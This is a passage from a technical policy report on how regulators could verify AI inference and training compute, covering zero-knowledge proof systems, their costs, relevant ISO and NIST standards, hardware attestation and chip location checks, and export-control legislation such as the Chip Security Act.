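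A real system uses far larger numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) works with remainders after division by a prime near 2.1 billion and draws the random values from a set of about 2^124. A false proof passes with probability about 2^-103. To avoid exchanging messages with every checker, the server computes the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot choose a convenient t.

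The server uses lookup tables for rounding and other steps that aren't multiplications, and proves that each input and output pair appears in the table. Different numbers can have the same remainder, as 20 and 117 do modulo 97, so the server must also prove that every value stays in a range where this cannot happen. Solberg's system needs about 7×10^11 lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because numbers such as the 8 in step 5 leak a little about the weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, hides the weights, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

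### What the proof covers

The proof shows that y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the exactly specified program F produces the reply y from the committed weights W, the prompt x and the random seed r. It does not show that W belongs to an approved model. For that, the regulator's list would have to contain the commitment, and somebody would have to link it to the model that the regulator examined. Anyone can recompute the commitment for open weights, but for closed weights, as Solberg notes, the company under suspicion computes it, and weights outside the permitted range would break the argument that values never exceed the prime. One extra proof per model would close this gap, but nobody has built it for Solberg's system.

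The statement also contains nothing about the machine. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, whichever GPU did the work. An operator can therefore train a model without producing a proof, just as it can do so without reporting the run.

Proofs do not reliably measure how much computing was done either. Song cites the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which the committed weights are zeros or have a simple structure, so a nominally large model takes very little work to run. An operator could in principle declare such a model and use the time saved for something else, as with the padded jobs that defeat re-running.

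Two systems that "prove inference" may prove different things. Solberg's proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of words and the stopping rule. By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the most likely next token given the text so far. Its optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule, but Solberg points out that a reply cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

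### What it costs to prove inference

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-13B (13 billion parameters) on 2,048 tokens. For Llama-2-7B, it took 388 seconds and produced a 183-kilobyte proof that could be verified in 2.4 seconds, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Many other systems have proved only smaller models or parts of models. *ZKTorch* (2025) covers all the models in a standard benchmark for small devices, plus Llama-2-7B. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, with proofs of under 4 kilobytes for each part of a layer. But proving one part took about 6 seconds at widths of up to 768, several times narrower than a current language model.

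The most recent systems are much faster, though their proofs are larger.

| System and model | Text proved | Proving time | Memory (GPU; host) | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 37 GiB; 101 GiB | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 72 GiB; 175 GiB | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 18 GiB; 72 GiB | 106 MiB | 20 s |
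| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | one 80 GB card; about 290 GB | 19 MB per request | 17 to 21 s |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B | one reply, sampled | 450 s | 84 GB card; about 100 GiB | 8 MiB | 11 s |

Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion parameters overstate FlashProve's lead, because only about 16 billion of them are active at a time. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Per active parameter and token, proving takes about as much work with FlashProve as it does for Solberg's dense model. The prover also has to commit to the model before the first request. This takes FlashProve about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

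The overhead is still very large. Solberg measures the cost of proving a reply at 41 to 50 times that of computing it with his own software, and about 90 times that of computing it with a faster commercial-grade engine, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Help Net Security reports an overhead of 72 times for FlashProve, rising to 94 at the heaviest load. Song cites measurements showing that the H100's confidential mode reduces throughput by only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. If the example site had to prove every reply at 50 times the cost, only about 200 of its 10,000 accelerators would be answering users, and the rest would be generating proofs. The confidential mode would reduce its capacity by the equivalent of 290 to 1,540 accelerators.

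Long prompts are a further obstacle. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, and Solberg's system ran out of GPU memory at 32,000, while current commercial models accept hundreds of thousands. At 16,384 tokens, about half of Solberg's proving time is spent on attention, the part of a model that compares each token with the ones before it. The computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt length. Even with enough memory, one GPU would take about nine hours to prove the computation for a 200,000-token prompt.

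Both systems also require the provider to change the model it serves. The proofs work with whole numbers, but AI chips normally compute with rounded fractions, so the prover converts the model to an integer version that behaves slightly differently. With Solberg, the integer model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, although two converted models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. With FlashProve, the mismatch is 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text. If 6.8% of positions differed independently, about one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. This is consistent with Ticong's report in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every position. An honest company that served the ordinary model could not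 prove those replies, so a regulator would have to test and approve the integer version, and the company would have to serve it.

Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the conversion. His system checks a random sample of the steps that the ordinary engine performed and allows each one a small rounding error. It rejected none of about 1.85 million honest matrix operations on five models. But at the default settings it accepts a provider that skips just under half of the computing. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computing raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6. The full proof has run at production settings only on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The demonstration with a 30-billion-parameter model used public weights and did not connect the proof to the served reply.

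### Proofs of training

A regulator concerned with compute thresholds would mostly want proofs of training, which are much further from use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that this is because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the state left by earlier steps. The proof has to carry that state through every update.

The measured examples are small. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the VeriML system took 16.7 seconds to prove 1.5 seconds of training on handwritten digits, and another system, zkDL, proved one update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the proving time for 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on synthetic numbers and adding up the times, without proving a completed run.

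The model from the discussion of the EU's threshold has 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens of training text, and training it takes 10^25 operations. At Solberg's best rate, 0.48 picoseconds per parameter and token, proving only the forward passes would occupy all 10,000 accelerators for roughly two and a half years, if each were as fast as his GPU. Including the backward passes would probably bring the total to about eight years, compared with 23 days for the training run. Even if proving became a hundred times faster, it would still take longer than the training.

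### Standards work on zero-knowledge proofs and related methods

NIST's privacy-enhancing cryptography project follows zero-knowledge proofs. NIST describes its aim as "future useful standards" but gives no date for one. The nearest thing to a formal process is NIST's call for threshold schemes, IR 8214C, finalised on 20 January 2026. In a threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of a key and must cooperate to use it. The call also covers "special" techniques that NIST has not standardised, including homomorphic encryption (category S5) and zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge (category S6).

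Teams must first preview what they intend to submit. In the first of three rounds, 23 teams sent 26 write-ups, according to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026), and the third round ended with talks on 13 October. Teams then submit full packages, each with a specification, a reference implementation and a report on experiments. After public analysis, NIST (2026) plans to publish a report that describes the submissions and may recommend further processes. A standard could follow, but the call does not commit NIST to one.

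The examples in the call are also much simpler than proving a language model's output. In NIST's illustration, someone proves that a number N is a valid RSA key without revealing its two prime factors. That is one short statement, whereas proving a long reply involves hundreds of billions of lookups. A standard for such short proofs might settle common components, such as how to derive random challenges by hashing, but would leave out everything specific to neural networks.

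ISO/IEC 27565, which ISO (2026) lists as a first edition from February 2026, gives guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs to reduce the sharing of personal data. A typical use would be a customer proving that she is over 18 without showing her date of birth. The standard describes functional requirements for several business cases but doesn't cover proofs that a program ran correctly.

ISO/IEC 4922 covers secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Part 1 (2023) gives general definitions, and Part 2 (2024) specifies methods that split each input into random-looking shares. A developer and an auditor could use these methods to test a model without showing each other the weights or the test questions. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues uses a TEE for this task. Multiparty computation would require much more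 computation and communication, and the result would still need a signature that outsiders trust.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that it cannot read. ISO/IEC 18033-6 (2019) standardises two older schemes that can only add encrypted numbers. The ISO/IEC 28033 project covers fully homomorphic schemes, which can also multiply. Its parts were still drafts in 2025. Neither standard would help much with verification, because an operator can perform the wrong calculation on encrypted data just as easily as on readable data.

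The most relevant reference material comes from outside NIST and ISO. ZKProof, an initiative of academics and companies that began in 2018, maintains a Community Reference on building secure and interoperable proof systems. NIST contributed to this work between 2019 and 2024. ZKProof formed a Standards Committee in 2023 to oversee working groups and specifications. Contributors keep revising the reference.

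### What a standard for AI proofs would have to settle

The main thing missing is a standard for the arithmetic. Sable and FlashProve each define their own integer version of a model, so the same weights can give different replies under the two. Even the rounding rule can change a reply, since rounding 2.5 up gives 3, while the common rule of rounding halves to the nearest even number gives 2. A standard would have to specify the size of every number, the rounding rule, the tables for functions such as softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), and how a seed determines random choices.

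The alternative is to let chips compute as they do now and standardise a tolerance for rounding error. Theorists have begun to study proofs for inexact arithmetic, for example in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). The size of the tolerance would affect security, because a provider could skip work and keep the resulting error within it. Song measured how much attention work a provider could skip on prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens without exceeding the rounding error. The upper bound was 34% to 55% of all computing, or 19% to 37% if the engine also recorded one extra value per attention step.

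Security levels need a common definition too. Solberg's 2^-103 includes 30 bits from making the prover do extra work for each attempt. Song offers 2^-40 for proofs that anyone can check alone, and 2^-20, about one in a million, for proofs whose random seed comes from outside. The 2^-20 level is acceptable only if the prover cannot keep trying privately until it succeeds, so the standard would have to specify who supplies the seed and when. It should also state which proofs must resist quantum computers. zkLLM relies on elliptic curves, whereas Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes.

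Test vectors (published inputs with known correct results) would have to include forged proofs as well as valid ones, because a verifier that accepts everything would pass any test that used only valid proofs. Song's list of 14 forgeries, including a truncated conversation and an altered hidden prompt, is a useful start. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one and one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and they agreed on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code describe the same system. A testing laboratory would need one authoritative text to compare them with.

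### Proofs for some steps, hardware for the rest

Proving every reply would take too much computation, but a regulator needs proofs only for a sample. Suppose the operator commits to all its prompts and replies for March, and the regulator then picks 300 at random, as in the re-running scheme. FlashProve could prove 300 short requests on one H100 in under an hour. Solberg's system would take about eight hours on one GPU to prove 300 requests of 4,096 tokens, and checking the proofs would take another hour and a half on one processor core. The sample would expose replies from another model as reliably as re-running does, and the regulator wouldn't need an isolated room with trusted computers.

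These systems prove a statement that includes the prompt and the reply, so the regulator would see customers' data. The regulator could avoid this by sending its own prompts through ordinary customer accounts and later demanding proofs of those replies. The operator must not be able to recognise these accounts, or it could run the approved model for them and a different one for everyone else.

The operator would prove a sample of replies and rely on attestation for the rest. The proofs would also help check the attestation. If a server's signed report names the registered model but the operator cannot prove a reply from that server, either the software is faulty or the report is false. With a stolen chip key, an owner could forge the report but not the proof.

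Small components could have a proof for every request. For example, a filter with 100 million parameters could screen prompts for a model with 32.5 billion. At 50 times the filter's own computing, proving it would add about 15% to the main model's work, close to the worst figure for the H100's confidential mode. The actual overhead would probably be higher, because Solberg's prover is less efficient on small jobs. The server would also have to show that the filter's output determined whether the main model answered, which it could do with a hash of the serving software signed by the TEE.

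A TEE could also perform the one-time conversion of a closed model to integers. It would load the registered weights, run the published conversion program, check that every weight is in range, and sign the hash of the original weights together with the commitment to the converted ones. Every later proof would depend on that signature, so the regulator would have good reason to supervise the conversion in person or have it repeated on another vendor's chip.

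## What a regulator would need before relying on attestation

The sixth premise of the example claim is that the law accepts the verdict. Even if every accelerator at the site is genuine, the reports are true and complete, and the verifier finds nothing wrong, the regulator still needs a legal right to demand those reports. A court also needs a reason to treat a failed signature check as evidence of a violation. A technical standard can supply part of that reason once a law, contract or licence makes it binding.

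### How a standard becomes binding

In the United States this often happens through government purchasing. Federal agencies must use modules validated to FIPS 140 when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, so companies that want to sell to them get their modules validated. Other NIST documents become binding by contract. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the example of SP 800-53, which contractors must implement under the federal acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. The firm thinks SP 800-239, NIST's draft on AI data centres, could become binding in the same way once it is final. But purchasing rules cover only what the government buys. A developer that sells a chatbot to an agency might have to attest the servers that run the chatbot without having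 to provide any evidence about the site where it trains its next model.

A contract clause can also go unchecked for a long time. The Defense Department required contractors that handle sensitive information to follow NIST's SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, and for years it largely took their word that they did. It did not begin phasing in a certification scheme until November 2025.

A statute or regulation can name a standard directly. US regulators call this incorporation by reference, and under the Federal Register's rules it covers only the edition that the regulation names. If a regulator incorporated the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 25706, the legal requirement would stay at SPDM 1.3.1, which lacks post-quantum signatures, until the regulator completed another rulemaking. A licence condition is easier to update, because the regulator can revise it when the licence is renewed.

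In the European Union, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard for a particular law, assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. A company that uses another method has to show that it is good enough. This approach would be attractive for attestation because legislators could require reliable evidence of training compute in one sentence and leave formats, key strengths and reporting intervals to engineers.

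### The precedent of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program

NIST and its Canadian counterpart have run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) since 1995. It is the closest working example of how a government can rely on technical evidence about hardware it did not build.

1. NIST's accreditation programme checks testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratory competence, and against extra requirements for cryptographic testing.
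2. A vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it. The laboratory tests the module and writes a report. For the cryptographic algorithms, a NIST server sends test cases and checks the module's answers automatically.
3. Government reviewers read the report and send questions back to the laboratory.
4. NIST publishes a certificate that names the module, its version and its security level, normally with an expiry date five years later.

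The certificate for Nvidia's H100 was number 5446, issued about 31 years after the programme began, an average of roughly 175 certificates a year. There are far fewer designs of AI accelerator than of cryptographic module, so a similar programme for accelerators would handle few cases. The problem would be the time each case takes, since the H100's certificate took about 29 months.

The procedure for a changed product depends on the size of the change. A change unrelated to security needs only a short submission through the vendor's laboratory. Fixes for published vulnerabilities have a shorter route, and moderate changes need a partial retest. If the vendor changes more than roughly 30% of the security-relevant features, the module needs a full validation. An accelerator scheme could copy this graded approach, but a firmware fix would still be uncertified for some time.

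A CMVP certificate covers a design, so it doesn't show whether a given site uses that design. Attestation could show this if the verifier accepted only the chip models and firmware versions listed on a current certificate. After a laboratory had examined the design once, hourly attestations would show that the chips match it.

Vendors choose the laboratories that test their modules, which creates a conflict of interest because a laboratory that fails too many modules may lose customers. The CMVP limits this by having government staff review every report and by requiring laboratories to keep their accreditation. A regulator that let AI companies hire their own verifiers would need both safeguards.

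### Certified procedures and signed evidence

ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard for conformity assessment (which includes testing, inspection and certification), defines "attestation" as issuing a statement, after a decision, that a requirement has been shown to be fulfilled. In this sense, attestation is done by a person or an organisation and need not involve a signed hash from a chip. If a regulation requires attestation without defining it, a company could comply by sending a letter.

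| Standard | Who has to meet it | Possible role in an attestation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Testing whether an accelerator's reports are true |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Certifying accelerator models |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Certifying the operator's procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate or verify claims | Judging the claim about March |

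ISO/IEC 17029 fits the example claim best. It distinguishes validation, which judges whether a claim about the future is plausible, from verification, which judges whether a claim about past events is true. A body accredited under it could use signed evidence, inspections and purchase records to issue an opinion on the whole claim about March. The body would need detailed rules for this field, which nobody has written.

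Companies are much more likely to hold certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems that SC 42 published in 2023. Both standards concern an organisation's procedures. The organisation decides which part of its business the management system covers, assesses its risks, chooses controls and explains any it leaves out. An auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. Certificates usually last three years, with a lighter audit each year in between.

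Suppose the operator of the example site requires a committee to approve every workload before it runs. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could confirm that the committee exists and meets, and that a sample of jobs has the right approvals. If an engineer ran an unapproved job without creating a record, the auditor would probably not notice. Hardware evidence could expose that job if the logging were complete, but it would not show whether the committee understood what it approved, who holds the keys that sign the list of approved workloads, or whether one person can change that list alone. A regulator could therefore use both kinds of evidence and should not accept only the certificate because it is easier to get.

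Standards for securing data centres have similar limits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) applies widely used standards to one case, a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. The standards include the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. The main finding is that they work well in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

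Several of the gaps it describes would also trouble a regulator:

- Most traffic in a training cluster flows between accelerators, while conventional security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building. The accelerator network has no points at which to inspect traffic or enforce rules.
- Existing standards say too little about the integrity of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which a regulator would re-run parts of its training.
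- A break-in to the management network, which controls firmware and job scheduling, could spread across the whole cluster.
- There is no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, so two sites might report the same event differently.

The Foundation recommends starting from the strictest set of controls in NIST's SP 800-53B and writing an "overlay", a document that adapts those controls to AI clusters. An overlay would probably be quicker to produce than a new standard, and it could use the legal routes that already exist for SP 800-53. But the Foundation's analysis is about protecting a lab from spies and thieves, so a regulator would have to add controls that send signed evidence to someone outside the company.

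### The rules that might use attestation

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the computing used in training and notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The developers supply the figures themselves. The Commission can ask for further information it needs to assess compliance, which could in principle include signed hardware evidence, but no provision requires companies to produce such evidence.

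In May 2023 the Commission asked for the Act's first standards by April 2025, a deadline the standards bodies missed. The request covers ten subjects, including record-keeping, cybersecurity and quality management for high-risk AI systems, but not hardware attestation. According to the *National Law Review* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

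Until recently, US export licensing for chips depended mainly on what buyers declared about the end use. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added a rule on remote access. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre that provides services to countries barred from buying them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, names Malaysia and Singapore as subjects of the new rules. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, calls the rule a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models.

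This rule comes closer than the others discussed here to needing workload attestation, because compliance depends on who uses the chips after delivery and, eventually, on what the chips run. An accelerator's report could show that the chip is at the licensed site, but not which customer's job it is running.

**The Chip Security Act.** This bill deals with location. FastDemocracy's legislative record, *Chip Security Act*, shows that members introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, along with two other bills on chip exports. According to Eastland's sources, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved its inclusion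 in the final package on 3 December, and he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Congress has not yet passed that package, so the bill is not law, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad, using techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Commerce would choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. If the Act took effect in December 2026, the first mechanisms and a final rule on reporting would be due by December 2027, and an assessment of stronger mechanisms by December 2028. Any requirement to build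 in the stronger mechanisms could come as late as December 2030.

Rehman, who writes that she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, because the statistics of sampling are valid only if the operator cannot predict the sample. She also notes that a central record of each exported chip's location and end user is optional. Such a record would be a partial chip register, omitting every accelerator that never left the United States.

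The strictest option is a location check by "ping". A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means that the signing key is within

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 750 km.

An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km/s, so a round trip over that distance takes a third of a millisecond. A check this accurate can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data hall from its neighbour.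 The check locates the key, so an owner who had extracted the key could keep it at the approved address and move the chip.

The industry's public and private assessments of these checks seem to differ. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement the requirements. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

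Nvidia has since taken a step in this direction. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them show the identity and location of their GPUs during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to less than 7% of the H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 alone. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but it has not disclosed when the requirement starts or any penalties.

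**State audit laws.** A law such as Illinois SB 315 relies on an outside auditor, so hardware evidence would enter through the auditor's methods. The auditor could accept a company's spreadsheet of training runs, or ask for signed records and check the signatures. Auditors will probably follow audit standards in making this choice, because an auditor who follows the profession's usual practice is hard to blame. Attestation could therefore become normal in audits even if no law mentions it.

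On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), the companies will "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that withdrew would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. It could still be a convenient place to try attestation, since it includes Nvidia, the main maker of accelerators, and several of its largest customers.

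### What a rule would have to settle

None of these instruments contains the procedural detail a regulator would need before acting on a machine's report. A workable rule would have to cover at least seven matters.

Today the chip maker often runs the verifier. That is tolerable when a customer wants to know whether a rented GPU is genuine, but if a regulator relied on it, a private company would decide whether its own customers had broken the law. A regulator could run the verifier itself, though regulators find it hard to hire the engineers this requires. It could instead accredit private verifiers, as the CMVP accredits laboratories. For a large site, using two independent verifiers with software from different suppliers would guard against a bug in either.

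The chip maker and the model's developer supply the reference values, and the regulator has to decide which ones to accept. It also needs rules for urgent changes. If Nvidia released a security fix on a Friday and the approved list wasn't updated until Monday, every site that installed the fix promptly would fail attestation over the weekend. To avoid this, the regulator could accept the maker's signed updates provisionally for, say, 14 days.

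*Permitted error rates.* Suppose the operator of the example site is honest, but one in 100,000 of its 7.44 million hourly reports for March fails because of a hardware fault or software bug. The regulator then receives about 74 false alarms. If each takes ten hours of work, they would occupy four or five people full time. Raising an alarm only after two consecutive failures would remove most of these if the faults are independent, but a bad firmware release would make thousands of chips fail together.

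The error rates of the indirect methods are less well known. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Classifiers that recognise training from activity data have reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, in cooperative conditions. At that rate, an honest site running 1,000 jobs a month would have about 50 misjudged, so a classifier can help a regulator decide where to look but should not trigger a penalty.

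*Failures and outages.* The rule must state how to treat a missing report. The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is a useful model. It would require companies to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. The rule must also cover the regulator's own failures. A verifier that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 45 minutes a month, and if that coincides with an hourly report, 10,000 reports go missing through no fault of the operator. The servers could store signed evidence and send it later, but they would need a proof of freshness other than the verifier's random number, such as the epoch markers that the IETF describes.

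*Appeal.* An operator accused on the basis of a failed report should be able to see the report, learn which comparison failed and have a different verifier repeat the appraisal. A repeat appraisal is possible only if somebody has kept the raw evidence, the reference values and the policy in force at the time. MITRE's framework publishes only a signed result, so an appeal would be difficult unless the server also kept the underlying measurements for some months. The rule should also settle whether the site may keep working during the appeal. Stopping 10,000 accelerators over a small discrepancy is hard to justify, but an operator allowed to continue could finish a large training run before a slow appeal ended.

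*Confidentiality.* Anyone who sees a new model hash on 400 servers can infer that a release is near, and the number of accelerators on each job indicates a company's plans. The rule would need to limit who sees the records and for how long, and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests where the law allows. Ansari also notes that data-protection law complicates transfers between the EU and the United States.

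A company with sites in ten countries will not want ten verifiers, so a regulator would need other countries to recognise its certificates. Existing agreements are only a partial guide to how this could work. Canada co-runs the CMVP, so its certificates serve both countries. Members of the Common Criteria's international arrangement recognise each other's evaluations, but in general only up to the second of the seven assurance levels, or somewhat higher for jointly written protection profiles. Evaluations against attackers with high potential go well beyond those levels, so a certificate that an accelerator resists its own owner would be among the least likely to be recognised automatically in other countries.

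### Objections and replies

The most common objection is surveillance. Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, says the bill cannot be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches and geofencing. The defence also says that location pings protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance.

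This is a reasonable answer for location checks, since a ping reveals where a key is and little else. It is less complete for workload evidence, which concerns what customers run. The better reply there is that the records could stay in a protected environment at the site, where approved software would work out the answer to the regulator's question and release only that. The text that the CAIS Action Fund quotes also limits what supporters of stricter control can expect, because a chip that refuses unlicensed work is close to what the bill says it does not require.

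The power of chip makers is another worry. Under Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia supplies the chips, the software and the certificates behind the evidence, and it decides which customers must take part. A regulator can reduce its dependence on the chip maker by running its own verifier and requiring open designs for the security components. Ansari mentions two open-source projects for roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra. The regulator would still depend on the maker to certify each chip's key.

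Compliant firms would bear costs that cheating firms avoid. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, expect the Chip Security Act to bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting duties. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen timing servers for location checks would cost under $1 million over several years. Attesting workloads would cost far more, because confidential computing slows the chips by up to 15% in the measurements cited earlier, and staff would have to maintain reference values and investigate alarms. These fixed costs weigh most on small companies. A regulator could exempt sites too small to exceed a training threshold within a year, but an operator might then divide its work among many exempt sites.

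The CAIS Action Fund replies that verification can also save money. A government that can check where chips go has less reason to ban their export, so makers could sell more. This is plausible, but it depends on the government relaxing its restrictions, and the bills now being considered alongside the Chip Security Act would tighten them.

Foreign governments complain instead that the root keys belong to American companies. A French or Indian regulator could run its own verifier but would still have to assume that nobody in the United States had forced the hardware maker to certify false keys or hand over real ones. Ansari treats such objections as structural. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would address the fear of remote disablement, but not doubts about whether the certificates can be trusted.

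A public, append-only log of every device certificate would make it harder for a maker to secretly certify an extra key. The maker would have to publish each certificate, and verifiers would ignore any that were missing from the log, so an extra key would leave the log with more devices than the factory had shipped. The log would not reveal a backdoor in the chip itself. Ansari considers a compromise inserted during design or manufacture more serious than attacks on individual chips, because it affects an entire production run.

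### How ready the mechanisms and standards are

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI into four levels of readiness, adapted from the scales that engineers use for new technology.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks in software, attestation with commercial TEEs |
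| Requires research and development | Plausible, without a working prototype | Attesting AI workloads, proof of training, counting operations on the chip |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Several parties jointly signing each training run |

Cloud companies already sell some forms of attestation, but versions that would satisfy a regulator on AI accelerators, or withstand a state with physical access, still require research. Ansari considers workload attestation well suited to domestic regulation and voluntary schemes. The mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as on-chip operation counters and proofs of training, are among the least mature. The practical advice is to fund the missing research and to avoid writing laws that assume it has succeeded, because unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility.

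The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the published literature, not a survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The rating for workload attestation looks slightly too pessimistic if the company that owns the hardware cooperates. The main limitation Ansari cites, from a 2025 source, is that confidential computing cannot yet span several GPUs, but Nvidia now advertises protection across a rack of 72. Chantasantitam and colleagues have also attested real operations on an H100. If the owner is hostile, the rating seems right.

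The survey by Ruiloba Portilla addresses the narrower question of whether existing standards would support such a scheme. It starts from three tasks for the parties: agree on the checking code, produce reliable records of what the servers did, and disclose conclusions from those records without exposing the records themselves. Standards help somewhat with the first two tasks and least with the third.

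The records can come from two kinds of system, which have different minimum requirements.

- *Production servers that attest their own logging.* These need a hardware root of trust, low-level software that enforces rules even against an administrator, and a way to measure software while it runs.
- *A sample re-run on separate servers.* This needs at least one verification server with a TEE, certified code for sampling and re-running, and commitments from the operator's servers. The commitments would be Merkle trees, which condense many records into one hash and allow anyone to check a single record against it.

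Of the 84 standards, 11 come from ISO/IEC and three from NIST. Only 12 apply to GPUs, and six are specific to AI. One covers protecting software while it runs. None specifies how to sample records, how to re-run them or how many matches are enough. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a minimum standard must combine remote attestation, protected input and output, and audit logs, and suggests starting with the CPUs that manage the jobs while GPU standards mature.

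These percentages are a poor measure of the field. Ruiloba Portilla found the standards by asking Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT in their research modes, then used AI tools to sort them, rate their relevance and judge the gaps. A human checked the classifications, but different questions would probably have produced a different list. Three NIST documents is clearly too few, given that FIPS 140-3, SP 800-193, SP 800-53 and the IR 8320 series are all relevant. The finding that no standard covers sampling and re-running is more credible, because the search was aimed at finding one.

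### How long it might take

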